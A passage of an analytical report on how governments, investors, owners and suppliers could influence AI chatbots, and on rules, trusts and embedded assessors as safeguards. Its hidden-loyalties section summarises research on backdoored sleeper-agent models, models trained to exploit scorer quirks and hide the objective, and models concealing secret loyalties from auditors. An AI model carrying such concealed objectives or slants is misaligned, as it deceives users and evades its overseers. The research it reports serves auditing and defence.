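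Finke and Casper can't tell whether the developers intended this bias. Anthropic instructs Claude, in its written principles, not to privilege the company's interests, so the bias seems more likely to be accidental in Anthropic's case. The bias also varies with the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, after showing them a post tagged with a company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic, GPT-5.5 gave no higher probability when it was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower one when it was Google. A user would not notice effects this small in a single conversation.

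### Money from the Gulf

Gulf governments own shares in two of Grok's main competitors. MGX, an investment fund that the Abu Dhabi government controls, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. It joined Anthropic's funding rounds in February and May 2026, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). The May round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) also lists Qatar's state fund among Anthropic's backers.

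Nobody has traced a change in either company's models to these investors. The rights that came with MGX's shares do not appear to be public. The Intercept, which is very critical of the investment, says the fund's stake in Anthropic is probably small and its influence probably limited, because it invested late.

In a 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that Gulf money would enrich dictators and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his reasons for taking it anyway. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He also wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success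 was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

He argues that a company that accepted only clean money but built second-rate models would have little say in how AI develops. The argument may be right, but it would justify taking almost any investor's money, and it gets stronger as models become more expensive to build. MSF could refuse European governments' money because private donors already paid for nearly all its work. Anthropic has no comparable group of funders who expect nothing in return.

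The decision is also in tension with Anthropic's rule against selling to firms with majority Chinese ownership, which reflects its fear of what an authoritarian state can make companies do. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is also an authoritarian state, and MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. The cases differ because a small shareholder can't give Anthropic orders. But soft power would be hard to detect, since it might mean only that a manager decides against publishing an evaluation of how Claude answers questions about Emirati prisons.

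A researcher could look for more direct effects by asking models from before and after each investment about human rights in the UAE and in a similar monarchy that holds no shares, then comparing the answers.

### National versions of ChatGPT

A government can also ask an AI company for its own version of a chatbot. In February 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, on a ChatGPT for the UAE government. The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to make the changes in post-training.

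Sheikh Tahnoon represents an investor in OpenAI, a business partner and a foreign security service. If the Emirati version takes a political line, it will be hard to say which of these roles led to it. The simplest explanation would be that the government asked for it as a customer.

On the day of Albergotti's report, OpenAI published its limits on such versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). A national version may use local languages and accents, follow local law and reflect local culture. OpenAI was already testing one for students in Estonia, based on the country's curriculum. OpenAI says localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires a version to leave something out, users must be told in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. The same applies to anything the version adds.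 No version may enable persecution or mass surveillance, or undermine people's participation in civic life.

Suppose someone in Dubai asks ChatGPT about a jailed critic of the government, and local law forbids an answer. Under these rules, ChatGPT could decline but would have to say that the law was the reason. It could not help the government by claiming that the critic did not exist or that the trial was fair. This is much better for users than the evasive answers that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models, because users who see the notice can look elsewhere. But Emirati law threatens life imprisonment or death for speech that damages "national unity", which is so broad that the notices might replace a lot of information.

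OpenAI's promises about facts and notices cover products it offers directly to consumers, but may not cover a version that G42 helps build for civil servants. The bans on persecution and manipulation cover every version, but they don't require balance. An Emirati official could then receive a slanted briefing with no notice that something was missing.

OpenAI will keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, so people there can compare it with the one abroad by asking both the same questions. The government version would be much harder to check, since outsiders may have no access to it. OpenAI promises to share more as it learns, but its policy does not provide for an outside body to test national versions.

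### Suppliers and large customers

Anthropic also depends on the companies that supply its computing power, including Musk's SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth that year, but its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold rate.

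Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". According to Fortune (2026), this condition was not in the press release, and it is unclear whether the contract includes it. Willison (2026), a programmer, assumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

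The length of the lease probably matters more. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports a first term of 180 days, after which the contract allows cancellation at 90 days' notice. Musk, who also owns a competing chatbot, could let the lease lapse for any reason, including needing the chips himself, without having to make an argument about humanity. There is no evidence that he has asked Anthropic to change Claude, but if he did, the company would have to consider the risk of losing those chips.

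PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest sources of revenue, and warns that a cut in either company's commitment would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its funding. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic carries no votes, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Even without votes, either company could put pressure on Anthropic through business decisions, such as how much computing power to offer and on what terms, and outsiders would have trouble telling that pressure from ordinary commercial choices.

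A customer can do more damage to an AI company than its own spending suggests. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic expected to lose far more business with other customers than the Pentagon's contract was worth. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not published how much of its revenue came from its largest customers, so outsiders could not judge how many others had similar power.

### Whether users leave a slanted chatbot

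Market competition should limit all of this influence. An investor gains from a slanted answer only while users trust it, and users who notice the slant can switch to another chatbot within minutes. Losing users would reduce the company's value, and with it the value of the investor's stake.

The argument works less well for small shareholders. Suppose a state fund owns 1% of a company worth $965 billion, and a scandal over slanted answers wipes out a tenth of that value. Shareholders together lose $96.5 billion, but the fund loses less than $1 billion. A government might accept that loss in exchange for more favourable coverage. Users are protected in this case because the fund lacks power over the managers, who would lose much more.

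Grok's record supports part of the argument. Users exposed all four changes in 2025, and xAI responded to each within days. But the changes were unusually easy to find, because Grok revealed its instructions, posted its replies in public and displayed its searches. If xAI added a slant in post-training and it appeared only in private conversations, users would have none of these clues. The Decoder notes that outsiders know little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect the bias they measured, so users could hardly notice it and leave.

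It is less clear that users left Grok after the incidents. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* mentions weak adoption by businesses, but businesses may have avoided Grok for many reasons. The worst damage to its reputation came in early 2026, when it produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, according to Euronews (2026). SpaceX has set aside about $530 million for legal losses, partly because of complaints about such images. The Jerusalem Post reports that it also warned investors that xAI might lose access to some markets because of the investigations. Much of the cost comes from regulators and courts enforcing laws on images, but few countries have a law against a chatbot that favours its owner.

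Some people also use Grok because of its politics. Musk has presented it since its launch as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, so a visible lean to the right may attract as many users as it drives away. Others come across it while reading X and use it without comparing it to competitors. Musk can also keep funding Grok while it loses users for longer than most owners could, since SpaceX earns money from rockets, satellites and renting chips to Anthropic.

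Some of Grokipedia's audience can't be relied on to leave, because they may never have chosen to consult anything that Musk owns. They encounter it in answers from AI systems, which had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to Koch and Posztos.

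## Published rules, trusts and outside assessors in AI companies

Users can't abandon a biased chatbot if they don't notice the bias, so some of the protection has to come from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the rules they train their models to follow, given bodies other than their investors power over their boards, and let outside researchers into their offices. They designed most of these safeguards against other dangers, such as a model that deceives its own developer, so it is uncertain how well they would work against a government or investor that wants the model to give different answers.

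### Written rules for models

Anthropic published a long "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and revises it often. Both companies use these documents in post-training.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on politics. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people of every political view. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but it should not invent a balance where the evidence is clear. OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and never to steer users towards their own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering, so the evasive answers that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models would break OpenAI's rules.

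The documents also deal with misuse by the company. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also tells Claude to help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company. OpenAI bars its models from treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, but the constitution doesn't explain how they work.

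Suppose a manager at Anthropic, hoping to please an investor, adds a line to the system prompt telling Claude to deny that a Gulf monarchy jails its critics. A model that has learned Anthropic's constitution well might refuse to mislead users. But if the manager can have the model retrained, the new training can remove that reluctance along with the old answers.

Each company can rewrite its rules without anyone else's approval. Outsiders can compare versions, so a change is hard to hide, but they can't stop it. A charity that signed the Red Cross movement's 1994 code of conduct is in a slightly stronger position, because it can't amend the code by itself when a donor complains. Anthropic's constitution applies only to its general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so it is unclear how much of it governs Claude Gov, the version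 for national security agencies.

Models follow these rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how models should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used each developer's own models as judges, so the results did not depend on a rival's model.

Two results described earlier bear more directly on independence. Claude played down Anthropic's controversies despite the instruction not to favour the company. GPT-5.5's mostly one-sided political answers seem inconsistent with OpenAI's default of objectivity, unless most of the questions had one well-supported answer. Nobody has shown that either company wanted these results, but they suggest that a published rule is better evidence of a developer's intentions than of its model's behaviour.

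### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's after someone altered them in 2025. Publication discourages the easiest kind of interference, in which an employee adds a line to the prompt and changes the answers users get within hours.

Publishing a model's instructions works only if the model receives the same text. Companies can add instructions through other code, as xAI did by accident, and a business that builds on Claude writes its own prompt, which it need not publish. An outside assessor with access to the company's systems could quickly compare the public and running versions, which would be one of the cheapest checks on political interference.

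### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose one of five directors at first and, in stages, a majority. An investor who wanted Claude to treat a government more favourably would have to persuade directors, most of whom the investor did not choose.

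Shareholders can still override the trust. In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majority would grow as the trust's power did, and that it included the failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment that might go wrong. Amazon's preferred stock carries no votes, so the supermajority would have to come from founders, employees and other investors.

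The trust can influence how Claude is trained only slowly, because trustees elect directors, directors supervise executives, and executives decide how to train Claude. By the time the trustees could replace a director over a slanted model, millions of people might have used it for months.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say when it reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

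The attorneys general let the plan go ahead with conditions. When directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further precautions or stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI must also give notice before major changes to its governance.

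These terms are harder to undo than the Model Spec because OpenAI can't cancel them by editing a document. "Safety and security" plainly includes a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it is much less clear that it includes one that flatters a president, and the company could treat that as an ordinary product decision. The Foundation and the company also had almost the same directors at the time of the restructuring, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. And an attorney general is a politician who may have an interest in what chatbots say, as Missouri's did when he wrote to AI companies about their answers on President Trump.

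Neither the trust nor the Foundation is publicly known to have blocked a decision about model behaviour. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei publicly refused the contract term, and there is no sign that the trustees had to intervene. They may have made it easier for him to refuse, since anxious investors could not simply elect a more obliging board, but that is a guess.

The nearest thing to a test of board control came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's charity, which then had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The dispute was not about a model's answers, but it showed that a board's legal power has little effect if the company's staff and main investor refuse to accept its decisions.

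### Hidden loyalties

A board can't object to a change it doesn't know about. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst version of this problem, in which someone with control over training, such as an executive, an engineer or a foreign spy, could give a model a hidden loyalty. The model would seem to serve all its users but secretly favour one person or group. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty might pass to the successor without anyone adding it again.

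They worry most about people using models with hidden loyalties to seize power, for instance through armed forces that rely on the models. Hidden loyalties could also serve smaller ends. For example, a model might behave perfectly until a user asks about a particular investor, then leave out one damaging fact. They recommend that companies forbid hidden loyalties in their published rules, spread control over training so that no individual can plant one alone, and let independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties.

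Further training may not remove a planted behaviour. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it left some of them better at recognising the trigger, so the behaviour became harder to detect.

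*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from the automated scorer used in post-training, including by exploiting the scorer's supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find it.

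The three successful teams had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They knew something was wrong, and the training data contained documents describing the scorer's quirks. An insider planting a loyalty would try to delete such evidence. The fourth team's failure is more worrying because governments, journalists and users normally have no more access than that team had.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, some of which were secret loyalties to a country. None disclosed its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools, some of which produced good evidence on their own but did little to help the agent reach the right answer. The agent did better against models trained on documents describing the behaviour than against models trained on examples of it, and training a model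 not to disclose its behaviour made the behaviour harder still to find. A careful insider would presumably choose the training methods that made the behaviour hardest to find.

In both projects the researchers knew what there was to find because they had planted it. When a real audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the auditors may have missed something. If they do find a slant, they still have to establish whether anyone intended it, and evidence of intent is more likely to be in the company's emails than in the model.

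### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

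OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four assessors. The table gives the main subject of each project. The descriptions of the OpenAI projects come partly from OpenAI's statements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, including how much AI speeds up its research |
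| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

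OpenAI's assessors get less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

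Those are the most important omissions for someone looking for signs of outside pressure on a model. An engineer who received an odd request about the model's answers on Saudi Arabia would probably mention it to a colleague on Slack, or perhaps to an assessor in the corridor.

### What assessors can publish

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have improved in one respect. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. Apollo says that under the new terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

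Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete report to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access or redactions there. This gives the Foundation a source of information that doesn't depend on OpenAI's executives, which may be more useful than the public report.

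METR can publish its reviews of Anthropic without the company's consent, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance and decides what falls into them. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing one unwelcome finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

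METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. This gave readers less chance to check the evidence. Redactions had mattered much less in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with noted exceptions, none of the companies had removed anything else important to the evaluators' conclusions.

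A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the missing material. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December to supply it, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). The refusal is defensible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to rivals and possibly dangerous. But the same clause might also let a company withhold evidence of political pressure. The best evidence would be an investor's contract or an official's email, and companies treat both as confidential.

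### Who chooses and pays them

The companies choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce employees who take part. OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Outside assessors differ in whether they take money from the company they assess. Transluce takes none from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power and office space. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, some of whom declined, and said that payment never depended on results. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Goodfire is the closest to an ordinary supplier among OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying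 Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

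The point about social ties is fair, but METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in print suggests that friendship hasn't silenced it. Its dependence on access seems a more serious weakness. METR could look for a new donor if it lost one, but it can't study Anthropic's internal models without Anthropic's permission. Médecins Sans Frontières had the same problem in Gaza, where private funding did not help it once Israel let its registration expire. Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, but bank examiners can enter a bank without its consent.

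### Whether anyone looks for political influence

The published descriptions of these projects mention no check for pressure from governments, investors or owners. Apollo comes closest, since it studies whether training gave models a reason to undermine the people in charge of them. But it tests whether a model works against its developer's intentions. If an owner orders a slant and the engineers train the model to adopt it, the model is doing what its developer intended and should pass. Transluce's work on manipulation might catch a model that pushes users towards a view, provided OpenAI's own tests already look for that.

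The assessors have good reasons for their priorities, since a model that evades human control could do far more damage than one that favours a shareholder. Checking for outside influence as well would not take many people. An assessor could ask for a list of every request from an official or investor to change a model's behaviour, compare it with the record of changes to training guidelines, and confirm that the published system prompts match the ones in use. Companies might refuse to provide the list, but an assessor with Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment could at least report the refusal.

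### The White House accord

Six AI companies promised to accept audits under an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The agreement is voluntary and also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

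The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The pledge leaves open what the auditors will examine. If each company picks its own auditor, it will have the usual influence of a client, because the auditor will want to keep its business.

The administration sponsoring the accord has ordered agencies to buy only "unbiased" models and tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work. It has little reason to ask auditors to look for pressure from the White House. If the framework becomes binding, officials could use its standards to bring back the demands about ideology that the General Services Administration dropped from its contracts, though nothing published so far suggests that they plan to.

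Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public money and a legal right of entry would free evaluators from depending on the companies they study, but would make them dependent on a government. The Red Cross also depends on governments for its budget, but treaties protect its role, and evaluators would have no such protection. An evaluator funded by several governments, or by a levy on all developers that no single official controls, would be better able to report that a government had pressured a company.
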